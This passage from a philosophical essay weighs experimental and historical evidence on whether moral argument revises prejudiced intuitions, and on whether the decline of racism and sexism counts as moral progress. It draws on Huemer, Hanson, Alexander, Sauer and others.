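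Lindauer and colleagues, including Singer, tested arguments for giving to charities that help the world's poorest people. Participants read a philosophical argument, a text on an unrelated subject, or nothing. They then said how much of a bonus they would give away if they were among the few to win one. Those who had read an argument pledged slightly more. However, giving up money one has not yet won is easier than giving up wages, and participants made their pledges only a few minutes after reading.

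Kumar and May add that arguments seem to work best here if they are as engaging as a story, citing experiments by Schwitzgebel, Christopher McVey and May himself. Rehren and Blunden cite the same team's work for nearly the opposite point, that when a moral argument does change people, it is not mainly because it makes them reason. Both interpretations are possible, because a reader who gives more after a vivid argument may have responded to its logic or to its vividness. To separate these explanations, researchers would have to vary the two independently.

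Professional ethicists are a less encouraging case. They spend their careers on moral arguments, but Schwitzgebel and others have found that they are no more likely than other people to vote, return library books, answer students' emails or give to charity. Eating meat is the main exception. Kumar and May reply that few philosophers study the ethics of returning library books, so these results are weak evidence about whether argument shapes views on abortion or capital punishment. The two also suspect that training in philosophy makes people better at rationalising.

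### One dilemma after another

Campbell and Kumar argue that experiments on trolley problems already show people using consistency reasoning. In one version, a runaway trolley is about to kill five people, and a bystander can switch it to a side track where it will kill one. Most people approve of switching it. In another, the only way to stop the trolley is to push a large man off a footbridge into its path. Most people condemn this, although it would also kill one person to save five.

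In 2012 Schwitzgebel and Fiery Cushman varied the order in which people judged a pushing case and a switch case. Participants who judged the pushing case first were more likely to rate the two alike, mainly because they were more critical of flipping the switch. On a seven-point scale, they rated the switch case half a point more severely, on average, than people who saw it first. Campbell and Kumar infer that people see no relevant difference between the cases and so apply their first verdict to the second.

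Rehren and Blunden reply that none of these experiments set out to study consistency reasoning, and that other explanations have more direct support. After judging one case, people may treat it as new evidence about the next, and this evidence may count more in one direction than in the other. Or the first case may draw their attention to a particular chain of cause and effect, which they then look for in the second. Neither process requires them to notice an inconsistency and decide to remove it.

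Even if Campbell and Kumar are right about the mechanism, order effects are poor evidence that reflection improves moral judgements. Everyone in the experiment eventually sees both kinds of case, so the order should not matter if people are settling on the better-supported view. A person may make her judgements consistent by extending whichever verdict she reached first, and a racist could become consistent in the same way.

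An average shift of half a point is also ambiguous. Every participant might have moved half a point, or an eighth of them might have moved four points while the rest did not move at all. These are very different results for a theory of moral change, because in the second case a brief exercise converted one person in eight. Rehren and Blunden find the average shift unimpressive compared with the change from thinking slavery just to thinking it unjust. Their comparison is fair if most participants moved a little, but the average alone does not show that they did.

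### How steady are moral judgements?

Some people change their moral judgements from week to week without hearing any argument. Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong (2022), in *How Stable are Moral Judgments?*, asked 288 people, most of them British, to judge six dilemmas in which one death would save several people. About a week later, the same people judged the same dilemmas with only the characters' names changed. They gave a different rating 49% of the time, and 14% of the time they switched between "should" and "should not". Judgements of the surgeon dilemma were the most stable, with only 8% of people reversing their view.

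Participants who changed their rating moved by 1.9 points on average. Averaged over all ratings, including unchanged ones, the shift was nearly one point in a week, about twice the effect of judging the pushing case first. Researchers can still detect an effect of half a point by comparing the averages of two groups, because random changes in both directions largely cancel out. But they couldn't distinguish an effect of that size from a single participant's ordinary fluctuations.

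In a third round, another week later, Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong looked for signs that these people had changed their minds for good reasons. They analysed the answers of 241 people. People who had changed a judgement once were more likely to change it again, and those who scored high on a test of open-mindedness changed no more often than others. About 16% said that they had changed their minds after thinking about the dilemmas or discussing them, but these people accounted for fewer than a fifth of the changed ratings. Some of the remaining changes probably came from careless answers, since people may take less care over an imaginary dilemma than over a real decision.

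Rehren (2020) analysed the same experiment in *On the Stability of Moral Judgment Over Time* and measured how much of the change lasted. If ratings only fluctuated around a fixed baseline, a one-point rise between the first two rounds would be followed, on average, by a half-point fall, giving a coefficient of −0.5. If every change lasted, the coefficient would be zero. For the dilemmas it was −0.39, so most of the movement was temporary. Kiley and Vaisey found similarly settled dispositions in surveys of the American public.

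Rehren also examined data on 127 people who had rated general moral statements, such as that it is wrong for rich children to inherit a lot of money while poor children inherit nothing. Over two and a half years, people reversed between 13% and 20% of their judgements, depending on the topic. Over the following year, they reversed 10% to 15%. These rates are close to those for the dilemmas after one week. If people had been steadily reasoning their way to new positions, one would expect many more reversals after two and a half years than after a week.

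An experimenter who asks for a judgement immediately after presenting an argument cannot tell whether the argument has revised an intuition or only unsettled it temporarily.

### From dilemmas to prejudice

Rehren and Blunden cite a review in which nearly 80% of published studies of reasoning and moral judgement used dilemmas about sacrificing one person for others, such as trolley problems. These dilemmas are an odd source of evidence about the causes of racial equality, because a participant loses nothing by changing her mind about a trolley, while a white shopkeeper who changed his mind about segregation in 1955 might have lost customers and friends. This suggests that laboratory experiments exaggerate what argument can do. On the other hand, people who have thought about race for years may have more to reconsider than people who have just encountered a dilemma.

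Most of this research also tests whether reflection makes people more utilitarian, meaning readier to do whatever has the best overall results, and that question has little to do with prejudice. In the same review, most experiments that encouraged or hindered reflection found no significant effect on moral judgement. Kara-Yakoubian (2025), in *Reflective reasoning enhances norm sensitivity in moral dilemmas*, describes a more recent study in which thinking about reasons made people more sensitive to moral norms but not to consequences. Such findings challenge the idea that reflection favours the greater good over rules. But they are poor evidence that reflection doesn't change prejudice, because both utilitarians and strict believers in rules can condemn racism.

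Research on persuasion gives a better reason for doubt. Rehren and Blunden cite a 2018 study by Stanley and colleagues, who found that giving people reasons has only limited power to make them revise moral decisions. But participants in such studies usually read arguments from strangers. Haidt disagrees with Kumar and May about most things, but they all expect the source to matter. In Haidt's theory, people readily adopt the judgements of those they like, and the need to get on with others also affects how they reason. Kumar and May think arguments work slowly, and best among people who trust each other. Megan Phelps-Roper spent years talking to people who had become her friends. A ten-minute experiment with arguments from strangers could fail to change people's intuitions even if conversations like hers often succeed.

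Her story is equally consistent with friendship causing most of the change. To find out, researchers would have to compare people whose friends offer arguments with people whose friends merely disagree, and follow both groups long enough to see which changes last.

A participant who gives a new answer may still have the old intuition. In most of the experiments described here, people had time to consider their ratings. A person with what Haidt calls a dual attitude would give the reasoned answer and keep the old reaction, so an experiment could record a success even though the intuition had not changed. The village study in West Bengal avoided this problem by testing automatic associations as well as opinions. Experience of women leaders weakened the men's associations, but the study did not test whether argument could do the same.

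### Could small effects add up?

Rehren and Blunden accept that small effects do not rule out a large role for moral reasoning. Someone who thinks about a moral question once may become slightly less confident of her view, then less confident still after the next discussion, until she gives it up. For this to happen, people must engage in moral reasoning fairly often, and most of the effect must last from one occasion to the next. Rehren and Blunden know of no studies that establish either. In Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong's experiment, almost half of the participants said they had thought about the dilemmas or discussed them between sessions. But the study had asked them about the dilemmas and was about to ask again, so they may have reasoned about them more than people ordinarily would.

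A little arithmetic shows how much depends on persistence. Suppose that each discussion moves a person by *s* points on a scale of seven, and that a fraction *r* of whatever she has moved so far remains when the next discussion begins. After many discussions, her total movement approaches

*s* + *rs* + *r*²*s* + … = *s* / (1 − *r*)

If each discussion moves a person's rating by half a point and half of the effect lasts until the next one, her rating will never move more than one point, however many discussions she has. If nine tenths lasts, it can move up to five points. Moving from 2 (firm disapproval) to 6 (firm approval) would require at least seven eighths of the effect to last from each discussion to the next. These figures assume that every discussion is as persuasive as the first.

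Effects can also add up across a population. Like the panel surveys, an experiment with a few hundred participants could easily miss a slow but lasting change that would greatly shift public opinion over several decades. The modest laboratory results are therefore equally compatible with argument having a large effect over a century and with it having hardly any.

Arguments also don't all push in the same direction. A white child in Mississippi in 1930 would have heard segregation defended far more often than attacked, and the small effects of those defences could accumulate too. Discussion favours the better view only if good arguments have some advantage over bad ones. Herec and colleagues found no such advantage in their first experiment and a very small one in their second. An advantage that small could easily be lost if people hear the worse argument twice as often, or hear it from someone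 they love.

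## Was it moral progress or only change?

Most people today would confidently call the decline of racial ranking an improvement, but most of them also grew up with parents, teachers and laws that condemned such ranking. A South Carolina planter of 1850 who could see the present would probably call the decline a catastrophe just as confidently. If he and they both judge history by the values their own time taught them, their verdicts show only that values changed. This is the circularity problem, and it bears on the fourth premise of the argument from past prejudices, that the result was morally better than what came before.

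### How random change can look like progress

In *Whither Moral Progress?* (2008), Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about rationality and AI, argues that if people measure moral progress only by how closely the past resembles the present, they will see progress even if values have changed at random.

To see why, suppose a society answers a hundred moral questions with yes or no, and in each generation every answer has a one-in-ten chance of flipping for no reason. A historian grades earlier generations by how often their answers match hers. On average, people who lived *k* generations before her agree with her on a fraction (1 + 0.8ᵏ) / 2 of the questions.

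| Generations before the historian | Average agreement with her |
|---|---|
| 10 | 55% |
| 5 | 66% |
| 3 | 76% |
| 2 | 82% |
| 1 | 90% |

The historian judges that people ten generations ago did little better than chance, and that morality then improved faster and faster until her own time. But nothing in this society ever got better. A historian who lived five generations earlier would have drawn the same curve, ending in her own time, and would have called the next five generations a decline if she could have seen them.

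One reply is that people do not assume their own morality is the best possible. Yudkowsky, for example, is unsure about the moral status of chimpanzees and can easily imagine a later civilisation condemning how people treat them now. He grants that this answers the crudest version of the worry, but it doesn't show that past changes were improvements.

Random change has detectable effects, however. In the model, about a quarter of the answers flip at least twice in ten generations, so the society often returns to views it had given up. Two societies that drift separately end up agreeing on only about half the questions. If real societies seldom returned to views they had abandoned, and independently came to agree with each other, their values probably did not change at random.

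### Huemer's case for moral truth

The philosopher Michael Huemer argues in *A Liberal Realist Answer to Debunking Skepticism* (2016) that real history looks nothing like a random walk. He calls a moral outlook liberal if it treats people as moral equals, respects the dignity of the individual and opposes gratuitous coercion and violence. He says societies have become more liberal on war, torture, execution, slavery, democracy, racial segregation, colonial rule and votes for women, and he finds it hard to think of an issue on which attitudes have moved the other way. The acceleration he sees over the last two centuries is weak evidence, because the historian in the model also saw an acceleration. His better evidence is that the changes fit together, kept the same direction for centuries and reached nearly every country.

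Huemer does not think genes can explain these moral changes, because Americans turned against segregation within a few decades, too quickly for genetic change to be the cause. Culture explains why a child today believes that slavery is wrong, but not why the culture changed. Local causes can't explain the whole trend either. Lincoln freed slaves partly to win a war, but slavery is now illegal in every country, and most of them had no such war. Someone who attributes the end of slavery to industry, and votes for women and the end of torture to two other causes, must also believe that all three causes pushed in the same moral direction by coincidence.

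Huemer's own explanation is moral realism, the view that some moral claims are true whatever anyone thinks of them, and that people can know some of these truths. He grants that emotion and upbringing shape most moral beliefs, but argues that in every society a few people are slightly less biased than the rest and notice some of its moral errors. Their views seldom differ greatly from those of their neighbours. John Locke, for instance, argued in the seventeenth century for tolerating other religions but not atheists. Once society has accepted these reformers' views, later reformers can correct further errors.

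Huemer argues that the injustice of slavery can explain its abolition, even if injustice itself causes nothing, because an explanation can work by making an event predictable. If moral beliefs tend to become more accurate, and slavery is unjust, people will probably come to see that it is. People also tend to abolish what they think is seriously unjust, so abolition was predictable.

Huemer's argument depends on the claim that moral beliefs tend to become more accurate. He says that reformers win because they reason better than their opponents and because intelligent, reflective people tend to hold influential positions, as authors, professors or political leaders. But the defenders of slavery included a Chief Justice and learned theologians. Influential people can spread whatever views they hold, so Huemer needs a link between influence and moral insight. He infers that link from general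 facts about intelligence and does not measure it.

His better answer to the circularity problem is to compare where the old and new beliefs came from. Natural selection and rivalry between groups would both favour the belief that one's own group matters more, whether or not it was true. The belief that all people are equals goes against both pressures. This comparison gives a reason to distrust racial ranking without first assuming that racial equality is right. But it supports equality only if the belief in equality did not have some other cause that would have produced it whether or not it was true.

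### Ties, cotton and shared causes

The psychiatrist and blogger Scott Alexander looks for such causes in *Contra Huemer On Morals* (2015), a dialogue in which a character called Berenice observes that almost nobody used to wear ties, but important people now wear them in France, Russia, China and Nigeria. These countries copied each other, so nobody concludes that ties are the objectively correct fashion. They copied political values too. India became a parliamentary democracy after Britain had ruled it, so its democracy is hardly an independent discovery.

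A long trend is no more reliable as a guide. Around 1450, Western countries went from having almost no colonies to acquiring them constantly. Berenice suggests that a Huemer living in 1750 could have declared colonialism a moral truth. He could also have cited the growth of the Atlantic slave trade over the same centuries as a supporting trend. Huemer might answer that the people of the colonies never shared the enthusiasm, so views did not converge worldwide. But then his argument would rest entirely on agreement among societies, and Alexander has already given reasons to doubt that societies came to agree independently.

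Berenice also replies to the claim that so many matching changes cannot be a coincidence. Over centuries, clothes have become plainer nearly everywhere. Charles de Gaulle dressed far more simply than Louis XIV, who wore furs, diamonds and red heels, and Mao dressed more simply than the Chinese emperors. This coherent trend may have a single cause. Once industry made ornate clothes affordable, they no longer distinguished the rich. Similarly, rising wealth might have changed attitudes to slavery, women and war together.

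Berenice suggests two ways this could have happened. The first involves disease. As in Buchanan and Powell's theory, people would become more relaxed about outsiders once infection was rare, and Berenice expects them to relax about sex too. (Romano and colleagues' finding that countries with more disease were no more partial to compatriots counts somewhat against this.) The second involves temptation. White Southerners could grow rich on cotton that slaves picked, so they cultivated a racism that excused slavery. Northerners, whose climate did not suit cotton, had much less to gain from slavery and found it easier to condemn.

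These two mechanisms have different implications for the fourth premise. If Northerners saw slavery more clearly because they had less to gain from it, the change in values removed a bias, which is close to Huemer's own view. Berenice partly agrees, allowing that compassion may be the drive that would always have prevailed if all else had been equal. The disease explanation gives modern values no such advantage, because it implies that fear of strangers made sense when strangers brought plague, just as tolerance makes sense now.

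Hopster (2019), in *Explaining historical moral convergence*, develops the case against Huemer more systematically. The trends on Huemer's list influenced each other. Campaigners for women's rights and campaigners against racism borrowed arguments and tactics from each other. Countries also negotiated shared standards, such as the Universal Declaration of Human Rights in 1948, after a war in which they had seen what a violently racist government could do. And when trade and migration bring strangers together everywhere, societies face similar problems and may adopt similar norms to solve them.

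Huemer thinks reasoning alone cannot explain the direction of change, because someone has to supply the premise that no relevant difference separates insiders from outsiders. Hopster answers that consistency reasoning can lead people to that view without special access to moral truth, but concedes that people can also restore consistency by treating some insiders worse. Consistency reasoning is therefore a better explanation of why moral views keep changing than of why they moved towards equality.

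Hopster's most telling evidence is that many of the reformers were demanding what they themselves were owed. If moral truths were like hard mathematical truths, small groups of experts should have discovered them instead. This description of the reformers fits the suffrage movement well but British abolition less well, since most British abolitionists had never been slaves. A realist could also say that people notice an injustice most easily when they are its victims.

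### Hanson on cultural drift

The economist Robin Hanson thinks wealth explains the trend much better than moral learning does. In *Testing Moral Progress*, a reply to Huemer, he cites research that finds two main dimensions along which countries' values differ. Richer countries score higher on one of them, countries' scores rise as they grow richer, and a sudden jump in wealth brings a jump in values. Hanson says this dimension covers many of the changes on Huemer's list.

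Huemer objects that the aristocrats of the past were rich and secure but far from liberal. Hanson answers that a country's wealth can affect people in ways their own wealth does not. For example, people in rich countries have far fewer children than people in poor ones, although the rich within a country may have about as many as everyone else. He admits that nobody has fully explained why values respond to a country's wealth.

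Hanson also thinks that rational learning would not produce the steady trend Huemer describes. If a woman can foresee that in ten years she will be more confident that the sexes are equal, she already has a reason to be more confident now. Her confidence should therefore change unpredictably, as surprising evidence arrives. A steady trend counts against perfectly rational learning, but Huemer never claimed to find that. In his account, custom holds people back, so each generation takes only a short step towards a conclusion that was available all along.

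In later writing Hanson treats the change in values as a danger. Cultures evolve because people copy each other's behaviour. According to a passage quoted in *Considerations on Cultural Drift*, this keeps a culture well adapted only if cultures vary enough and those that do badly face enough pressure. A farming village whose customs led to famine would shrink or lose its land to a neighbour with better customs. This rarely happens to rich, peaceful countries, and their elites increasingly share one outlook, so a harmful norm can spread widely before anything stops it. In *I Fear Maladaptive Culture* (2024), Hanson writes that reason is not the main cause of today's rapid changes in norms.

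*Staying Like Foragers* sets out Hanson's theory that this drift has a direction, with people returning to the values of the small bands in which humans lived before farming. These bands shared decisions and resisted anyone who tried to dominate them. Farming required more hierarchy, which people can give up when they feel rich and safe. To test this, Hanson asked three large language models to list 100 cultural changes in the West in each of four periods and to judge whether each change went towards forager or farmer ways. Of the changes they could classify, 37% went towards forager ways between 1400 and 1726, 59% in the next century, 65% in the one after that and 89% between 1926 and 2026.

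The early figure supports Alexander's point about 1750, since most changes before then apparently went the other way. But the same models chose and scored the changes, and they learned history mainly from modern writers, who may write most about the changes that led to their own world. Some of the rise to 89% could therefore be the illusion in Yudkowsky's example.

The theory also fits racism and sexism imperfectly. Forager equality applied within the band, so Hanson has to add that travel, trade and education made elites think of the whole world as their band. He also quotes a passage that describes forager bands as having no dominators "outside the family". Men had the most power over women within the family, so a return to forager ways would not obviously end that power.

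Hanson judges a culture mainly by whether it can last. He thinks the descendants of groups like the Amish, who have many children and keep apart from modern culture, may replace present civilisation. But a norm can help a society last and still be cruel. Many long-lived empires kept slaves. If Hanson is right, people should not treat the direction of recent change as evidence of moral truth, but his theory does not imply that racial equality was a mistake.

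### Judging the method

Some philosophers try to avoid circular reasoning by asking how people reached a moral view, without first deciding whether the view is right. Blunden and Lane (2024), in *Vindicating universalism*, compare this to testing a drug. A doctor who defends a drug by pointing to patients who recovered may have picked only the cases that support her claim. A trial in which neither doctors nor patients know who received the drug gives better evidence, whatever the result.

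Anderson and the philosopher Philip Kitcher apply the same idea to morality. Anderson criticizes the method of powerful people who discuss right and wrong only with each other. Kitcher rejects the idea, close to Huemer's picture of reformers, that a few people with special insight discover moral facts for everyone else. Both want everyone affected by a norm to discuss it with sympathy for each other. Both also recommend "experiments in living", in which people try out an arrangement to see how it works. Kitcher would allow unequal opportunities only if such trials had revealed a real difference in what people can do. Anderson asks what each person gains and loses under an arrangement.

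The old prejudices do badly by these standards. Only men could vote when Switzerland rejected women's suffrage in 1959. Southern legislators extended segregation after stripping most Black citizens of the vote. Villages in West Bengal, by contrast, tried women leaders, and the men who had doubted that women could lead learned that they had been wrong.

Blunden and Lane sympathise with this approach but think it assumes part of what it sets out to prove. Anderson says the discussion should include everyone because moral insight requires being receptive to others "in their full humanity". That presupposes moral universalism, the view that all human beings have equal moral standing simply as human beings, which few societies accepted until recently. A slaveholder could say that he had consulted everybody whose opinion mattered. To show that his method was faulty, Anderson has to say that the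 slaves' opinions mattered too, which the slaveholder denies.

The objection leaves some of the method intact. A slaveholder who claims that his slaves are contented needs their testimony as evidence, whatever he thinks of their moral standing, and they must be free to answer honestly. Similarly, a man who says that women cannot govern has to let some women try. Anderson and Kitcher can therefore fault the factual claims behind racism and sexism without assuming equality. They need universalism only against an opponent who gets the facts right and still says that slaves' suffering doesn't count.

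Blunden and Lane answer that opponent by arguing that norms that apply to everyone help large numbers of strangers cooperate, especially if people follow them for their own sake. A trader who is honest only when it benefits him is a poor partner for someone who will never meet him again. Blunden and Lane offer this as a reason for confidence in universalism, not as proof that it is morally right. The reason is weaker for people at the bottom of society. Rome managed large-scale cooperation among strangers while keeping slaves, because force could make the slaves work. The need to cooperate explains why people give equal standing to partners whose goodwill they need, but slave owners thought they could do without their slaves' goodwill.

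### Progress as learning

The German philosopher Rahel Jaeggi also judges change by how it comes about. In *Progress and Regression* (2025), she describes progress as a learning process in which people respond to crises, solve problems and enlarge their experience. Regression blocks such learning. She aims partly to avoid ranking whole societies as advanced or backward, a practice Europeans once used to justify ruling others.

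In *Trust the Process*, Sauer (2025) objects that learning is neither sufficient nor necessary for progress. The Nazi officials who met at Wannsee in 1942 to coordinate the murder of Europe's Jews were using experience to solve what they regarded as a problem. Conversely, when a country lets gay couples marry, it extends an existing solution to people it had excluded for no good reason, and nobody needs to have become better at solving problems. Jaeggi could reply that the Nazis had blocked the learning that matters, since they silenced anyone who might have challenged their idea of the problem. But to say which learning matters, she would probably have to appeal to the victims' interests, and that is a moral judgement about the result.

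Sauer sees nothing wrong with saying openly that one society treats women better than another, which does not justify invading the second. He also denies that past and present values have equal standing. He thinks moral views often develop as modern physics did, by correcting errors in older beliefs. To show this, he adapts Mill's test of asking people who have tried two arrangements which they prefer. Sauer says he knows of no society that gave up slavery and then wanted it back.

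France is a counterexample, because it abolished slavery in its colonies in 1794 and restored it under Napoleon in 1802. Afghan girls have also lost access to secondary school since the Taliban returned to power in 2021. These reversals do not defeat the test, but they show that one should ask individuals, including those at the bottom, rather than "society". Napoleon had never been a slave, whereas the freed people of Guadeloupe had lived under both arrangements and fought his troops to stay free.

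Sauer also argues that past societies seldom agreed about their own cruelties. A historian who says that people in the American South thought slavery was acceptable leaves out the opinions of the slaves. Many people at the time wanted equality, so it is not just a value that the present imposes on the past. The point is weaker for sexism, because many women defended the old rules. But Mill might have replied that women who had never been allowed to try an alternative could not compare it with those rules.

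### What "better" can mean

Suppose that a man in 1900 believes that women should not vote, and later changes his mind. A realist such as Huemer can say that his old belief was false and his new one is true. Anti-realists, who deny either that there are moral truths independent of what anyone thinks or that people can know them, cannot say this, but they can still call the change an improvement. Some mean that he has moved towards the view he would hold if he knew the relevant facts and made his convictions consistent. Kitcher means, roughly, that the new norm better serves morality's function, which is to make people respond to each other's needs and cooperate. Others judge the change by their own values, and don't think that the history of those values is a reason to give them up.

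Realists and anti-realists disagree most clearly about an opponent who is fully informed and consistent. Lincoln's imaginary slaveholder would be one if he knew all the facts and accepted that anyone cleverer was entitled to enslave him. A realist can say he would still be mistaken. An anti-realist who measures improvement by a person's own standards has to admit he would have made no error, though she can oppose him as firmly as before. Few actual racists were so informed and consistent, and most relied on false beliefs or on rules they would never have let anyone apply to them.

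A society's values can therefore improve even if Huemer is wrong about why they changed. *The dynamics of moral progress* attributes progress mainly to changes in social and economic conditions and in what people are in a position to know, and its account does not presuppose moral realism. The wealth Hanson cites and the shared problems Hopster cites could be such conditions. Even if prosperity was what made people less cruel, those they would otherwise have mistreated were better off.

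### Who counts, and how much

Huemer could hardly think of an issue on which attitudes had become less liberal. *The Narrowing Circle*, by the pseudonymous essayist Gwern Branwen, describes many cases in which people withdrew moral concern. Ancient Greeks honoured gods, shrines and sacred animals and consulted oracles about affairs of state. Families once made offerings to dead ancestors, while many people today cannot name their great-grandparents. In 1379 a bishop founded New College, Oxford, largely so that its chaplains would pray for his soul for ever. The college now says two such prayers a year. Gwern argues that believers in an expanding circle count every expansion as progress and explain away every contraction, usually by saying that the excluded beings do not exist. He asks whether the circle has expanded or only shifted.

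Someone who stops sacrificing to Apollo because she no longer believes in him has not become less caring. Gwern himself quotes C. S. Lewis making a similar point, that a man who stops setting mousetraps because he thinks there are no mice has not become more humane. But the point also applies to the decline of prejudice. If a white employer hires Black workers only because he has learned that they are as capable as white ones, he may have corrected a factual error without changing his values. The workers are better off, but his case is weak evidence that reflection can revise a moral intuition.

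Prisoners are a more troubling example, because they certainly exist. Gwern cites a US Justice Department estimate that 216,000 people were sexually abused in American detention in 2008, and notes that prison rape is a common subject of jokes. There are no comparable figures for earlier centuries, when people were punished in horrific ways, so it is hard to say whether people care less about prisoners than they used to. The example does show that leaving prisons out of a list of moral changes makes the changes look more like steady progress.

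In *Beyond the Expanding Circle*, Ruiz (2026) argues that the image of the circle conflates which beings count morally with how much each of them counts. He calls these the width and depth of moral concern. Ruiz pictures Singer's view as a cylinder because it gives equal weight to comparable interests. Most people's concern is more like a cone, which slopes down from their families to strangers and animals. The two views can include the same beings and still lead to very different treatment of them.

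This matters for sexism, which, as Ruiz notes, rarely denied women all moral standing but gave their interests less weight. But unequal weight does not explain everything wrong with sexism either. A Victorian husband might have cared about his wife's happiness as much as his own and still thought he should decide what would make her happy. Explaining what was wrong with that requires the idea that adults should make their own decisions. Ruiz treats a better understanding of autonomy and consent as a separate kind of moral progress.

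Ruiz gives other examples that the expanding circle leaves out. People once thought interracial relationships immoral and casual sexual harassment trivial, and in both cases they misjudged actions rather than who has moral standing. Giving less weight to sacred objects or to the nation can also be an improvement, so some of the contractions Gwern describes may be progress. Ruiz argues that if defenders of the expanding circle stretch it to cover all these cases, the phrase becomes another name for moral progress and explains nothing. Buchanan and Powell had earlier reached a similar conclusion, that there are several kinds of moral progress and they can't be reduced to one.

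### Which verdicts depend on the account

We can judge some of these changes to be improvements without a theory of moral truth, and even Hanson could accept those judgments. The claims that women cannot govern and that Black people cannot live in freedom are false. Someone who gives up a prejudice because she has learned this has better reasons for her views than she had before.

Calling the end of slavery, legal segregation and the legal subjection of women an improvement requires further argument, but very different accounts support it. Huemer can say that these practices were unjust. A constructivist, who appeals to what people would accept on reflection, can say that most defenders of the practices broke their own rules. Anderson and Kitcher can point out that the defenders silenced the people who knew most about the harm. Sauer can appeal to the judgment of people who lived under both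 the old and the new arrangements. Hanson's test of whether a culture lasts doesn't settle the matter. A thorough relativist will add that the change was better only by present standards, but she must say the same about the end of human sacrifice, so she has no particular reason to doubt the verdict on racism.

Agreement among the accounts is weaker evidence of progress than it looks, because philosophers did not arrive at them independently. Buchanan and Powell start by treating the decline of racial discrimination as a clear case of progress, and few philosophers would keep a theory that implied it was a change for the worse. The evidence that depends least on assuming progress is that the old rules relied on false factual claims and that people who lived under them wanted to be free of them.

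Other verdicts depend on which account is right. Only a realist can say that the decline of racism was the discovery of a truth that did not depend on anyone's attitudes. People who reject all racial ranking still disagree about what equality requires, and so about whether racial preferences in hiring are progress. The decline of the belief that a man should earn the money while his wife keeps house is also an uncertain case. It was an improvement insofar as women became free to choose, but most of these accounts give no reason to think that a couple who freely choose the old arrangement have made a worse choice than any other.

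The accounts also differ on whether the process behind these changes will bring further improvement. If Huemer is right, a society that corrected its views on race will tend to correct its other moral errors too. But if Hanson is right, the same process could next lead people to adopt worse values, which they would probably also mistake for progress.

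## Does the model extend to other intuitions about value?

The men in West Bengal who had lived under a woman council chief corrected a belief about what women can do but still preferred male leaders. A prejudice can therefore decline without any change in what people value. This affects what we can learn from its decline about other intuitions, such as that pleasure is good, that animals matter less than people, or that nobody has a duty to create new people.

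Imagine three employers in 1960 who hire only white clerks. The first thinks Black applicants are bad at arithmetic, and changes his policy when he sees their test scores. The second has always believed in giving everyone a fair chance, but notices that "everyone" includes Black applicants only when his daughter asks about it. The third knows Black applicants are able, but thinks hardship in a Black family matters less than hardship in a white one. He eventually comes to think that both matter equally.

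The test scores corrected a false belief, and the daughter's question led her father to apply more widely a principle he already accepted. Unlike the employer who came to care equally about Black families, neither man had to change his view of what is valuable in itself. Someone who thinks reflection could revise the intuition that pleasure is good needs examples like the employer's, because no test score bears on whether pleasure is good, and the intuition is not a principle that people have applied too narrowly.

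Most of the changes whose causes are reasonably clear did not involve revising basic preferences. Lincoln extended to B a right that A already claimed for himself. Some Americans probably became more tolerant of gay people because they came to believe that sexuality is inborn. Romano and colleagues still found a preference for compatriots, which requires no false belief about foreigners, in nearly all of the 42 nations they studied. This suggests that reflection corrects factual errors and inconsistencies more readily than it changes basic preferences, though people may also have kept their preference for compatriots because it is partly justified.

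If, as Haidt's theory suggests, white Southerners believed in Black inferiority only because it excused a ranking they already felt, the ranking was a basic judgement after all, and its decline is a better precedent for revising other basic judgements. But then evidence against racial inferiority probably did little to cause the decline, and it is harder to say what did. The evidence that reasoning changed the old prejudices is therefore weakest for those that most resembled basic intuitions about value.

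Michael Dickens's essay *Notes on the possibility of moral progress* (Philosophical Multicore, 2026) lists four moral claims that he cannot imagine any investigation proving or disproving: pleasure is good and suffering is bad; only experiences matter in themselves; other people's experiences matter too; and everyone's experiences matter equally, whatever their species. Dickens notes that people in the 1700s could have concluded from the last claim that slavery and misogyny were wrong. But most British abolitionists condemned slavery without accepting such a strong claim, so their success is weak evidence that argument can persuade a whole society of it.

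### Those who cannot object

*Convergence and Compromise* (Fin Moorhouse and William MacAskill, Forethought, 2025) credits much of the progress against discrimination and cruelty to groups that campaigned for themselves. Enslaved people escaped, revolted and published autobiographies, and women petitioned and marched. Chickens cannot campaign for themselves, although people kill about 200 million of them a day, and people who do not exist cannot complain that nobody created them. The paper adds that engineers may one day design digital minds that enjoy serving and never complain, even if their servitude is wrong.

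But people can also campaign for others. Most Britons who petitioned against slavery had never been slaves. Small children have never organised, but many countries protect them from factory work. Parliament passed a law against cruelty to cattle in 1822, eleven years before it voted to end slavery in most of the empire.

A group can gain protection without speaking for itself, but its sympathisers then have less evidence about what it needs. Researchers can see whether a hen struggles and which of two kinds of cage she chooses, but they cannot observe possible people. Anderson and Kitcher advise including everyone affected, and Sauer advises asking those who have tried both arrangements, but nobody can do either when the question is whether someone should exist at all.

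Racism and sexism also relied on claims that evidence could refute. Some defences of eating animals rely on such claims too, for example that fish feel no pain. But two people can agree about everything a pig feels and still disagree about whether its pain matters as much as a person's. They can also agree about how happy a possible child would be and disagree about whether that happiness is a reason to have the child.

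Dickens expects facts to settle more of these disputes than this suggests. One of his examples is person-affecting views, which hold, roughly, that an outcome can be worse only if it is worse for somebody, so not creating a happy person is no loss. He argues that if personal identity is not a deep feature of the world, creating a new person does not differ in any relevant way from changing the course of an existing life, and these views fail. This is consistency reasoning based on a philosophical discovery. But someone could accept the discovery and still care about the difference between creating a person and changing a life, just as people care about national borders without thinking they are natural. Dickens allows that some version of the person-affecting view might survive.

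The historical record is also a biased sample of moral errors, because people can recognize only the ones they have corrected. Suppose 20 of a society's moral intuitions are mistaken, and reflection corrects five of them in a century. The society's historians can list those five mistakes but not the other 15, because they still hold those intuitions. It will seem to them that reflection has corrected every error, even though it has corrected only a quarter of them.

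Changes for the worse are just as hard to see. Moorhouse and MacAskill give an example that depends on total utilitarianism, the view that the best outcome is the one with the most total well-being. If American women had never averaged fewer than four children, the United States would now have more than a billion people. A total utilitarian could therefore regard the change to small families as an enormous loss, but lists of moral mistakes hardly ever include it.

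### Williams on unrecognised catastrophe

Evan Williams (2015), in *The Possibility of an Ongoing Moral Catastrophe*, argues from the same history that present societies are probably doing something terrible without knowing it. He uses "moral catastrophe" to mean serious, large-scale wrongdoing for which many members of a society share responsibility. He has in mind harms closer to death or slavery than to insult.

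Williams's first argument is inductive. Almost every past society oppressed people for irrelevant reasons, fought needless wars or tortured prisoners, and many of those responsible sincerely thought they were doing right. The Romans were rightly proud of abolishing human sacrifice, but they still crucified people and kept slaves. Williams's own parents grew up when Americans took racial segregation for granted. If present values are correct, his generation is the first to find them obvious, and he thinks it would be naive to assume that it happens to be the one that got everything right.

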